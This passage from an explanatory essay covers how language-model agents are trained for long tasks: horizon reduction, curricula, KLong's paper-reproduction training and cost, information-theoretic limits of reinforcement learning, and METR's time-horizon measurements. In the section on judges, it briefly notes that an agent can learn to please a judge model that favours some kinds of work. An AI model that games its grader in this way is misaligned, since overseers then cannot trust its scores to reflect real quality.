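This explains slow learning more easily than it explains collapse. *From Outcomes to Actions* offers a partial explanation for collapse. Over many rounds of tool feedback, a model increasingly produces low-probability tokens, such as meaningless or repetitive ones. Training on these tokens makes the updates to the model noisier, and filtering them out can reduce the risk of collapse.

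A separate Sudoku experiment helps to tell the two mechanisms apart. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies, an older method that makes a small random change to all of a model's parameters, lets the altered model attempt the whole task, and then moves the original model towards the changes that scored well. Leaving out constants, a single attempt contributes the following to each kind of update:

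$$\text{reinforcement learning: } (R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{H} s_t \qquad\qquad \text{evolution strategies: } (R-b)\,\epsilon$$

As in the earlier policy gradient formula, $R$ is the score, $b$ is its average and $s_t$ is the change that makes action $t$ more likely. $\epsilon$ is the random change made before the attempt. The update on the left is a sum of $H$ terms, one for each action. If the terms are roughly uncorrelated and no single action has much influence on the score, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to $H$. The update on the right contains one random change however long the attempt lasts, so its variance doesn't grow in this way.

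Zheng and colleagues blanked out 5, 10 or 15 cells, let the model fill at most one cell per action, and rewarded only complete solutions. With the same amount of computation, evolution strategies and GRPO did about equally well at 5 and 10 cells. At 15, evolution strategies were 12.5 percentage points ahead of the best GRPO run. Both methods received only a final score, so the result suggests that credit assignment is part of the problem. But the evaluation used only 32 puzzles at each length, so 12.5 points is about four puzzles. Evolution strategies don't solve the exploration problem either, since a batch in which every altered model fails also provides no training signal.

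### Shortening the horizon

Kim and colleagues recommend horizon reduction, which means changing the task or its training so that fewer decisions separate an action from its reward. They tried two ways of doing this.

The first was to give the agent macro actions, which bundle several actions into one. The model can then fill three cells per turn instead of one, so a puzzle with 30 empty cells takes 10 turns rather than 30. Macro actions kept training stable and greatly improved success rates. WisPaper also reports that models did better when they could choose how many actions to bundle than when the number was fixed.

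With macro actions, the model still has to get all 30 cells right. If it gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it solves 21% of the puzzles whether it fills the cells singly or in threes. The benefit must therefore come from things that happen once per turn. Each turn is another chance to misread the board or write an invalid command, and it adds more text that shares the credit or blame for the final score. If the 95% applied to turns instead of cells, going from 30 turns to 10 would raise the success rate from 21% to 60%. Macro actions should therefore help most when the individual decisions are easy but the model loses track of the puzzle between them, and less when each decision is hard.

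The researchers also divided the task into subgoals. In Sudoku, a subgoal can be completing one of the nine three-by-three boxes, and the model gets a reward for each box. With 30 empty cells, a box has a little over three to fill on average. A model that is right 95% of the time on each cell completes such a box correctly about 84% of the time, so it has plenty of successes to learn from. A mistake in the last box also no longer counts against the work on the first.

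Subgoals, like the immediate rewards Cotra considered, require a reliable way to judge unfinished work, which is easier to find for a partly solved Sudoku than for a half-written business plan. Macro actions don't require this, but they don't make oversight easier, because an overseer has fewer points at which to step in and more to check at each one.

Horizon reduction had already worked in a very different setting. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour. They used simulated robots that had to move eight cubes into place, solve a button puzzle called Lights Out, or walk through a giant maze. Their largest datasets held a billion steps, a thousand times the usual size.

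None of the four standard methods tested could solve all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. Performance often levelled off far below 100% as the data increased. Models up to 35 times larger did somewhat better on some tasks but did not master them. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects, but those versions are simpler as well as shorter, so these results alone don't show that length caused the failures.

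To isolate the effect of length, Park and colleagues used a toy task that works like a combination lock, with a row of up to 512 positions and two possible actions at each. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent learns a value for each action, which is an estimate of how well things will go after it. In the standard method, the agent updates each estimate using the estimate for the next position, which may itself be wrong. These errors build up, so they are largest far from the goal, where the chain of estimates is longest.

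The remedy is to include more real steps in each update before relying on another estimate. With 64 steps per update, information from the end of a 512-position lock reaches the start in 8 updates instead of 512. papernotes' *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, a summary of the paper, reports that with one-step updates the error in the values grew sharply with the length of the lock. Changing the model size or learning rate did not fix this. On the robot tasks, methods that shortened the horizon did much better than the standard ones, using the original small models.

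The mechanism differs from the one in the language-model experiments. Exploration can't be the problem, because the agent doesn't explore and the record already covers the behaviour it needs. The errors are also systematic, so more data doesn't average them out as it would random noise. In both lines of work, length can prevent learning altogether under one training method and do much less harm under another. How much extra training a long task needs therefore depends on the method as well as the task.

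Shortening the horizon also has risks. Nidadala and Guthi prove that learning only from segments of a fixed length can lose information that no further processing can recover. For instance, if a robot picks up a key at step 3 and needs it at step 200, no ten-step segment contains both events. Losing such links evidently does little damage on Park and colleagues' tasks, but it may do more on other long tasks.

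### Lengthening the task in stages

A trainer can also leave the long task as it is and build up to it with a curriculum. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) made long tasks by chaining short school arithmetic problems, with each answer feeding into the next. In one example, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so she earns $10. Betty wants a $100 wallet, ten times that amount. She has half the money and gets $15 from her parents and $30 from her grandparents, so she needs $5 more. That 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter James writes to each of two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. The model sees all three problems at once and gets a reward only if the last answer is right. A program can check that answer instantly, however long the chain is.

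The model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, solved 82.79% of single problems before this training. The second column below shows the results expected from that rate if the model's errors were independent. The actual results were far lower.

| Problems in the chain | Expected if errors were independent | Before training | With the curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 35% | 59% |
| 3 | 57% | 20% | 38% |
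| 4 | 47% | 6.7% | 19% |
| 5 | 39% | 3.6% | 9.8% |

Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains need skills that single problems don't exercise, such as keeping track of earlier answers. They write the chance of still being right after problem $j$ as

$$s_j = p \, c_j \, s_{j-1}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy on a single problem and $c_j$ is the reliability with which the model handles the extra demands of a chain at that point. (They use a different letter for $c_j$.) Working backwards from the table, $c_j$ is about 0.51, 0.69, 0.40 and 0.64 for the second to fifth problems. These values don't fall steadily, so there is a large penalty for having to use earlier answers at all, but no clear sign that each further link is harder than the one before.

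Under this model, Motwani and colleagues prove that if a trainer uses only full-length chains and scores only the final answer, the number of attempts needed in each batch grows exponentially with chain length. A curriculum avoids this growth and gives a signal comparable to rewarding every step, even though the model still gets a score only at the end of each chain.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model gets each new link right half the time before training on it and 99% of the time afterwards.

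1. An untrained model completes a ten-link chain once in $2^{10}$, or 1,024, attempts. For a twenty-link chain, it is about once in a million.
2. Under a curriculum, the model trains on one link until it is reliable, then on two, and so on.
3. When it reaches ten links, it has already mastered nine, so it succeeds with probability $0.99^9 \times 0.5$, or about 46%. It needs about two attempts to see a success.
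4. At twenty links, the probability is still about 41%. The number of stages has doubled, but each stage remains manageable.

The argument depends on the model becoming very reliable at each stage. If training raised the reliability of each link to only 90%, the chance of success would be 19% at the tenth stage and 0.3% at the fiftieth, so success would still fall exponentially, but more slowly. The model in the experiment was well short of the required reliability after the curriculum, when it solved 59% of two-problem chains and fewer than one in ten five-problem chains.

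Motwani and colleagues used a curriculum of chains of one to five problems, starting with the shortest, with 200 training steps and 200 examples at each length. Training on chains of up to four problems raised accuracy on five-problem chains from 3.57% to 9.23%, so when the model moved on to those, it needed about 11 attempts per success instead of 28. Training only on five-problem chains gave no improvement on long chains, because there were too few successes to learn from. A random mixture of all the lengths didn't help either, even with the same amount of computation. Since the mixture included plenty of short chains, the order seems to matter as well as the content. The curriculum also raised accuracy on harder mathematics benchmarks by a factor of up to 2.06.

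Developers of research agents now use similar curricula, although they usually increase the number of turns an agent may take instead of the length of the task. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes an agent that answers difficult questions by searching for and reading documents. Its training begins with a small budget of tool uses and expands in stages to 75 turns. When the agent had the full budget from the start, it often lost the right line of research in early attempts and then took many useless actions, which used computation and from which it learned little. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites an earlier study in which large fixed budgets made training unstable and gradual expansion helped. It also finds that the benefit of allowing more turns levels off at a point that depends on the task, as one would expect once the budget exceeds the number of actions the task requires.

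### When practice on short tasks carries over to long ones

If a model could learn everything it needed from short tasks, trainers could avoid most of the cost of long ones. Kim and colleagues found encouraging signs of this. According to WisPaper, a model trained on Sudoku puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could also solve puzzles with 45, which were not in its training. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* says in its lay summary that agents trained on shorter tasks could "often" handle longer ones without further training.

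The likely explanation is that stable training on shorter puzzles makes each step more accurate. If errors are independent, a model that gets each cell right 98% of the time solves about 40% of 45-cell puzzles. If training on shorter puzzles raises that accuracy to 99.5%, the model solves about 80%. But the skill carried over only to longer puzzles of the same kind. The models struggled with puzzles that needed a solving technique the training puzzles had not required.

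Results on the arithmetic chains were more mixed. Training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on four-problem chains from 6.70% to 15.55%. Training on single problems raised accuracy on two-problem chains only from 35% to 39% and did not improve it on longer ones. A model apparently has to practise using one answer to get the next before training helps it on longer chains.

Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, found a much sharper failure. Their agents process tables of data in 4, 8 or 16 steps. At each step the agent chooses between two instructions, such as sorting a table or removing some of its rows, and writes the command that carries it out. Each step produces a new table, and a program checks all the required tables exactly. A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained on 4-step workflows completed all 20 test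 cases with 4 steps, 5 of 20 with 8 steps, and none of 20 with 16.

In this supervised training, the researchers showed the model the correct action at every step, so neither exploration nor credit assignment can explain the failure. The model could also learn the longer task, since a version trained on 16-step workflows completed 17 of 20.

Longer workflows put more information in front of the model, because the full view shows the contents of every table produced so far. Nie and colleagues also tested a compact view, which shows the contents of only the tables needed for the next step and lists the others by name. In this view, the model trained on 4-step workflows completed all 20 of the 8-step workflows and 18 of the 16-step ones, with no further training. After the fourth step of the 16-step workflows, it chose correctly between two options 50.4% of the time in the full view, which is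 about chance, and 98.3% of the time in the compact view.

The compact view gives the model some help, because the researchers used the correct next action to choose which tables to show. It also isn't a general remedy, since models trained on 16-step workflows in the compact view completed all 50 test cases in that view but none of 50 in the full view. Adding a note about which tables mattered improved results in the full view but didn't close the gap for the model they tested.

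Model size can't explain why the two studies' results on transfer differ, because their main models are the same size. The increase in length can't explain much either, because it is similar in both. Going from 20 or 30 empty cells to 45 makes a puzzle 1.5 to 2.25 times as long, and going from 4 steps to 8 makes a workflow twice as long. The training method is a possible explanation, since a model that learns from its own attempts may get more practice at recovering from mistakes than one that studies only correct actions. The form of the task is a more plausible one, because the compact view restored nearly all of the lost performance without any change in training.

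A Sudoku grid stays the same size however many cells are empty, and the model needs to see only the current board. Once it has filled 20 of 45 empty cells, it faces a board with 25 empty cells, much like those it trained on. The later steps of a long table workflow, however, are unlike any in a shorter one, because they display more tables than the model has ever had to handle. The arithmetic chains fall in between, since the model must track a growing list of answers, but each new problem usually needs only the last one.

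On this explanation, practice on short tasks should carry over well to long ones when each moment of a long task resembles some moment of a short one, and badly when material from earlier steps accumulates. Many long jobs do accumulate material, such as the code, messages and earlier decisions in a software project. Larger models may handle the accumulated material better. Without any training on the workflows, a 27-billion-parameter model completed 16 of 20 workflows with 16 steps each in the full view. The pattern also varies between tasks. When Nie and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, practice in the compact view improved its choice of individual actions in both views.

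## Reinforcement learning on tasks that take hours per attempt

Reproducing a published machine-learning paper can take an AI agent more than 12 hours, because it has to read the paper, write the code without seeing the original, run the experiments and fix whatever breaks. *KLong* trains an open agent with 106 billion parameters mainly on this task, and calls it infeasible to let every attempt run to the end before the model learns from it. A training run of 200 model updates, the length used in *Elastic Horizon*, would take 100 days at 12 hours per update.

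### Shortening a 12-hour task

KLong learned first by imitation. A stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, attempted thousands of reproductions, and the researchers kept the good ones as examples. The records were too long for the model to take in at once, so they cut each one into pieces:

1. Every piece begins with the task description and the part of the record in which the agent reads the paper.
2. The rest of the piece is a stretch of later work, as long as the model's context allows.
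3. Neighbouring stretches overlap, so the model sees how the work continues from one to the next.

Suppose a record has 500,000 tokens, including a 20,000-token opening, and the model can take in 100,000 at once. If each piece includes the opening and overlaps the previous piece by 10,000 tokens, the record becomes seven pieces totaling 680,000 tokens, 36% more for the model to process. Splitting the record still loses some connections. If the agent made a decision at token 100,000, a piece that covers tokens 300,000 to 380,000 won't show it unless the agent wrote it down and read it again.

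The researchers then used reinforcement learning with a time limit of two hours per attempt, later raised to four and finally six. When time runs out, the system stops the attempt and a judge model scores whatever code the agent has written. The judge gives partial credit because, with a pass/fail score, nearly all these interrupted attempts would fail and the model would learn nothing from them.

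| Stage of training | Score on PaperBench | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| General training only | 38.63 | |
| Imitating the split records | 55.92 | 17.29 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.29 | 1.37 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.65 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.59 | 3.94 |

On PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 papers to reproduce, imitation provided 17 of the 24 points gained. It also lengthened the agent's attempts from 115 turns and 1.5 hours to 733 turns and 8.9 hours. The largest gain from reinforcement learning came with the longest time limit, but the later stages build on the earlier ones, so some of that gain may come from additional training.

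### Who grades the work

A program can't check a reproduced paper the way it checks a Sudoku grid. For PaperBench, each paper's original authors wrote a rubric, a branching list of what a good reproduction must contain. Training requires far more tasks than PaperBench has, so KLong automates the work. One agent collects papers from three leading conferences, and a filter selects them for quality and impact. Another agent reads each paper and its official code, then writes the rubric. The agent in training can't open the official code because its address is on a blocklist.

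This pipeline works because someone has already done the research and published the answer. An agent working on a new research question would also need a rubric, but there would be no official code to base it on.

The judge is also a model. PaperBench's official judge is OpenAI's o3-mini, but during training the researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model, partly to save money and partly to avoid training the agent to please the official judge. They compared the two arrangements on the work of three models:

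| Model graded | Official judge, human-written rubrics | Cheaper judge, agent-written rubrics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 60.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.9 | 33.6 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 | 13.2 | 14.6 | 1.4 |

Both arrangements rank the three models in the same order, which the researchers take as evidence that the cheaper one is sound. This is a weak check, because the models are so far apart that even a crude judge could rank them, whereas reinforcement learning depends on telling apart several attempts at one paper by the same model. A judge that is equally generous to all the attempts does no harm, because the method compares each score with the group's average, but if it is more generous to some kinds of work, the agent will learn to produce those kinds. In the table, the gap between the two arrangements grows from about one point to eight as the work gets better, which gives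 some reason for concern.

### What one attempt costs

On short tasks, reinforcement learning spends most of its running time generating text. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at over 90%. Much of that time is spent waiting for the longest answers. In the paper's tests on mathematics problems, more than half of the answers ended within a few thousand tokens, but a few ran almost to the limit of 32,768. In the standard procedure, the model can't learn from any answer in a batch until the longest is complete, so most of the machines stand idle.

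Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to start twice as many attempts as the batch requires, stop when enough have finished, and resume the others in the next round. This raised the number of tokens generated per second by 8% to 44%, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. The drawback is that an older version of the model wrote part of each resumed attempt. No attempt in their experiments spanned more than five versions, and they don't know whether training would stay stable if attempts spanned many more. Attempts that last hours could easily span that many if the model kept updating while they ran.

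A time limit like KLong's prevents a few slow attempts from holding up the rest, but it moves the delay to grading. Nearly all the attempts reach the limit and go to the judge at the same time, and the machines that run the agent sit idle while the judge works through the queue. KLong therefore started the next round of attempts before grading was finished.

Long tasks also take time in the environment, the computer on which the agent works. In one of KLong's attempts, the number of turns rose quickly while the agent was reading and writing code, then more slowly while it waited for experiments to finish. The waiting adds hours but few tokens or decisions.

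The researchers don't report what any of this cost in money, but a made-up budget gives an idea of the proportions. Assume the following for one attempt at reproducing a paper:

- The agent takes 700 turns and writes 500 tokens in each, at $3 per million tokens.
- At each turn it also rereads 50,000 tokens of earlier text, at $0.10 per million. Rereading is cheap because the system stores most of the earlier processing.
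- The average attempt lasts six hours and the slowest in the batch lasts 12. The machines that run the model stay reserved throughout, so they are idle half the time.
- The experiments need one rented graphics processor for six hours, at $2 an hour.
- The judge checks 100 items in the rubric and reads 50,000 tokens for each, at $0.20 per million.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 350,000 tokens | $1.05 |
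| Rereading | 35 million tokens | $3.50 |
| Waiting for the slowest attempt | Doubles the cost of writing and rereading | $4.55 |
| Environment | 6 hours | $12.00 |
| Grading | 5 million tokens | $1.00 |
| Total | | $22.10 |

With 256 attempts per update, the batch size Zhou and colleagues used, each update costs about $5,700 and 200 updates cost $1.1 million, excluding the cost of adjusting the model itself. At the same prices, a 10,000-token answer to a mathematics problem would cost about six cents, including the waiting. The paper takes 35 times as many written tokens but costs about 370 times as much, so counting written tokens greatly understates the cost of long attempts.

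Grading is a small item here only because a model does it. If an expert had to spend three hours on each attempt at $100 an hour, the total would rise to $321, 93% of it for grading. The cost of training would then depend mostly on how hard the work is to check. This would link training cost to oversight more directly than a shared dependence on length does. The trainer has to pay for grading every attempt, while a user of the finished system pays only for checking the work they want checked.

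### How little a pass or fail can teach

Long attempts are expensive to run, and a pass/fail score gives little in return: at most one bit per attempt, against about 3 bits per token in pretraining. Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, made this estimate in the essay that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published. He reaches the pretraining figure in three steps:

1. GPT-4 has about 100,000 different tokens to choose from. Specifying one of them takes about 16 bits, if nothing is known about which are likely.
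2. Some tokens are much more common than others. A model that has learned their frequencies gets only about 11 bits from seeing which one comes next.
3. The preceding text makes the next token more predictable still. Late in pretraining, each token offers about 3 bits.

As a rough check, he assumes GPT-4 has about $10^{12}$ parameters, which can store about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens. That also comes to 3 bits per token.

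Ord's estimates for reinforcement learning depend on how many tokens a model writes per score. He bases his figure of 10,000 on DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model that wrote about 12,000 tokens per competition problem, while a later version wrote 23,000. At 10,000 tokens per score, the ceiling on information per token is 30,000 times lower than in pretraining. His figure of a million is for agents. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens for each task in one of its test suites, including the tokens it read, and Ord guesses that the model would have written about a million. At a million tokens per score, the ceiling is three million times lower than in pretraining.

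A long task usually yields less than the full bit that a 50% success rate would give. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, extended the calculation in an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the most it can learn from the result, on average, is

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}$$

A pass/fail score carries only about 0.08 bits of information when the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts. A longer task yields less information per token because each score takes more tokens to produce and, if the model succeeds less often, also carries less information. A curriculum that starts with shorter tasks helps with both problems.

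Ord's figures are upper limits, and partial credit of the kind KLong's rubrics provide can raise them. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in principle contain 32 bits of information, though he doubts a model could use more than a few of them. Even 32 bits per million tokens would leave a gap of nearly 100,000 to one.

Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning has worked so well because it teaches narrow skills in depth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at the games they practised, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. KLong's results fit this guess reasonably well. After extensive reinforcement learning on research papers, it solved only slightly more tasks of other kinds: 314 of 500 software repairs instead of 304, and 8 of 48 hard command-line tasks instead of 7.

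*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, starts from the same puzzle. Reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates, yet with 256 attempts per update, those updates provide at most 2,560 bits. Pretraining gets about that much from 850 tokens, or a page or two of text, which is too little to expect a noticeable improvement in the model.

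Millidge argues that the few bits reinforcement learning provides are all about whether the task succeeds. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every word, and most words have little to do with task success, so most of the information in pretraining is noise for someone who cares only about the task. As evidence, he points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, although imitation provides a signal on every token. If the number of bits were decisive, imitation should work much better.

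He also thinks this explains why reinforcement learning works only on models that are already good. A few well-targeted bits of information can make a small, precise change to a model, but they can't teach it a language. Developers therefore add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the work it will later practise. This raises its success rate before reinforcement learning begins, so it has less to learn from the scores. KLong's imitation stage served much the same purpose.

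Millidge calls his account speculative, and it answers only part of Ord's argument. It explains why one bit can be very valuable, but getting that bit still takes a million tokens on a long task and 10,000 on a shorter one. However, to predict a slowdown, Ord's argument also needs the premise that reinforcement learning keeps getting less efficient relative to pretraining, as it would if developers had to train on longer and longer tasks. If it were always 10,000 times less efficient, it would need far more compute from the start, but every tenfold increase in compute could still bring the same improvement as before.

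### Why progress has not slowed

In spring 2026, Dwarkesh Patel offered prizes for short essays on questions he couldn't answer, including why AI progress hadn't slowed as tasks got longer (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*). A few years earlier, there were two reasons to expect a slowdown. An agent might have to work for days before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, so each unit of compute would yield less feedback. Developers had also increased the compute for reinforcement learning enormously between GPT-4 and o3, and they couldn't repeat that increase right away. Yet progress had stayed fast and might even have been speeding up.

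In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord argues that scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap because developers started with so little of it. If it accounts for 1% of a model's training compute, using ten times as much adds only about 9% to the total. He estimates that by November 2025, developers had increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Once it matches pretraining compute, as a chart from xAI suggested it had for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5.

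He also found that scaling up reinforcement learning brings modest returns. OpenAI's models needed about 10,000 times as much of it to go from 20% to 80% on a competition mathematics test, while the same gain took only 100 times as much computation when answering. He concluded that cheap growth was nearly over, with perhaps one or two more jumps to come.

This explains progress up to 2025 well, but Patel was asking about 2026, when the cheap growth should have been running out. Developers may have been making the last of the cheap increases, or they may have been paying more because an agent that can do longer tasks is worth more to customers. The return on reinforcement learning may also be better than Ord's estimate, which relies on a few published charts for one mathematics test.

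Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, suggests that developers have learned to get more out of the same chips. He thinks that mistakes affect a training run's efficiency more than brilliant ideas do. For example, GPT-4's first training run reportedly added up many small numbers in a format too imprecise for the job. Fixing a few such errors could make up for much inefficiency elsewhere.

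There is little public data to test this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives its author's impression that developers achieve about the same share of a chip's theoretical speed from year to year, because keeping newer and faster chips busy takes constant work. If that is right, better use of the hardware can't explain much. Goedecke's explanation could still be right, though, because a chip can run at full speed while a bug ruins what the model learns.

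Goedecke also proposes that progress may have slowed without anyone noticing, because people find it hard to judge a system about as clever as they are. This could be true of general impressions, but METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete don't depend on impressions, and they show faster growth.

Finally, he suggests that long tasks demand traits other than intelligence, such as persistence and familiarity with tools, which developers can instil cheaply. When Apple researchers gave models versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle that needed hundreds of moves, Goedecke says, the models refused to try because the solution would be so long. They could easily have written a program to produce the moves. KLong is better evidence for this view than anything in his essay. Imitating long records made the agent work six times as long and raised its score by 17 points, before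 it had received any reward for a long attempt.

Patel has since given more weight to data. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and thinks developers have mainly given them broader and better data. His earlier essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes Millidge on developers paying doctors, scientists and other experts billions of dollars to write questions, answers and examples of their reasoning. Reliance on such data would help explain why compute has not been the obstacle that people expected. It would also mean that much of the cost of long tasks has moved from computing to expert labor, and that some of the work of oversight is done in advance, when experts write worked examples and rubrics.

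Patel's reasoning applies to what he calls a "naive policy gradient world", in which a model learns only from the final results of complete attempts. KLong's training differed from this at every stage. It began with imitation, then used shortened attempts and partial credit. This avoided much of the cost of training on long attempts, but it required a teacher model that could already do the task and a judge that could score unfinished work.

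### When longer attempts add only cost

Allowing an agent more turns per attempt doesn't always improve its success rate. *Elastic Horizon* trained separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each with a different turn limit, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps such as shopping and email. Raising the limit from 10 turns to 30 increased success from about 17% to about 60%, counting the best of eight attempts. Raising it from 30 to 60 left success about the same but doubled the cost of each training update. On BFCL, a benchmark of simpler tool use, success plateaued at about 20 turns.

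They then built a controller that adjusts the limit during training. It finds the number of turns within which 90% of recent successful attempts finished, adds ten, and gradually moves the limit towards that total. The limit settled on the plateau whether it started at 10 turns or 50. On AppWorld, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 50% success with 28% fewer tokens than under a fixed limit of 50 turns. The saving had shrunk to 6% by the time each version reached its best result.

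The method is sensitive to its settings. Average success fell from 39% to 12% when the allowance was five extra turns instead of ten, and to 26% when it was 15. Some of the method's lead over rival schedules, which reached 36% to 37%, may therefore come from a lucky choice of setting. The researchers repeated the main experiments three times with the smaller model, but not with the 14-billion-parameter one, because each run took about 85 hours on eight processors. Such long runs made the results harder to check, since nobody can tell from a single run how much is luck.

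Dang, Just and Jia (2026) found a similar plateau in imitation in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on about 59,000 records of a stronger model working at a computer's command line, varying only how much of each record the model learned from. Each version then attempted every test task eight times.

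| Tokens used from each record | Training time | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 hours | 24 | 78 |
| 8,000 | 22 hours | 25 | 97 |
| 12,000 | 35 hours | 29 | 111 |
| 16,000 | 51 hours | 26 | 110 |

Going from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens added 15 hours of training but did not increase the total number of successes. Because this is imitation learning, sparse rewards and credit assignment cannot be the reason. Dang and colleagues suggest that the later parts of the records are more varied, and so harder to learn from a limited number of examples.

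Models trained on short excerpts tended to give up after an error, while those trained on the longest ones tended to carry on after they should have stopped. On a task that involves the text editor Vim, the model trained on 16,000-token excerpts succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts and took 23 rounds of commands on average, while the model trained on 8,000-token excerpts succeeded in 5 of 8 and took 13. The difference in successes means little by itself, since Dang and colleagues treat gaps of one or two as noise. Persistence helped on a task that required repairing a failed software build, where the model trained on the longest excerpts succeeded in 7 of 8 attempts and the others in two or three. Across all the tasks, it gained 18 successes and lost 19 compared with the model trained on 12,000-token excerpts. Its successful runs were also about 18% longer, so an overseer would have more to read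 for the same amount of finished work.

Training in stages gave better results. When the researchers trained first on 8,000 tokens per record and then on 16,000-token versions of half the long records, the model succeeded 122 times after 39 hours of training, compared with 110 times after 51 hours without stages. They chose the half that the partly trained model could predict best, but a random half did almost as well, with 121 successes. Most of the benefit at that length therefore seems to come from learning the short part first, as it did with the chains of arithmetic problems.

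## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete

Training on long tasks is worth its cost only if the finished models can do long tasks. METR measures this with the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026. Measuring the horizon has become more expensive as the horizon has grown, because METR has to know how long people take on a task before it can interpret a model's result.

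### How METR computes a horizon

Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI.
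2. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, it is a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
3. The model attempts each task six times, and each attempt passes or fails.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
5. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

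The curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task in human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are then $(h/t)^{\beta}$, which makes a small example easy to work by hand. Suppose a model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds are 4 at half an hour and 1/4 at eight hours:

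$$\left(\frac{h}{0.5}\right)^{\beta} = 4 \qquad\qquad \left(\frac{h}{8}\right)^{\beta} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives $16^{\beta} = 16$, so $\beta$ is 1 and $h$ is two hours. Two hours is four times half an hour and a quarter of eight hours, so it is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. Real results never fit a curve exactly, so METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the results on all its tasks most probable.

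The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and is a poor guide to how long the model runs. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people. METR counts work as one long task only if nobody could easily split it up. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are one-hour tasks, whereas debugging a complex system can be one long task because each fix reveals a new problem. The time a person needs for a task is therefore a rough proxy for how many decisions in it depend on earlier ones.

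### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

The same curve gives the length at which a model succeeds with any other probability $p$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the example above, the 80% horizon is half an hour, a quarter of the 50% horizon. Curves for real models can be much shallower. In an analysis of its own modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, then the top-performing model, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.6. The table shows the formula's results for a 12-hour horizon with each slope.

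| Success rate required | Horizon if $\beta = 1$ | Horizon if $\beta = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 71 minutes |
| 90% | 80 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 20 seconds |

Accumulating errors can't explain all of this. If a model made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, as in the $p^n$ formula, its success rate would halve with every 12 hours of task length, and its 80% horizon would be almost four hours. The actual figure is less than a third of that, probably because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length can't explain why a model fails one task in all six attempts and passes another of the same length every time.

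Some of the gap comes from how the curve is fitted. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures make the fitted curve shallower. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

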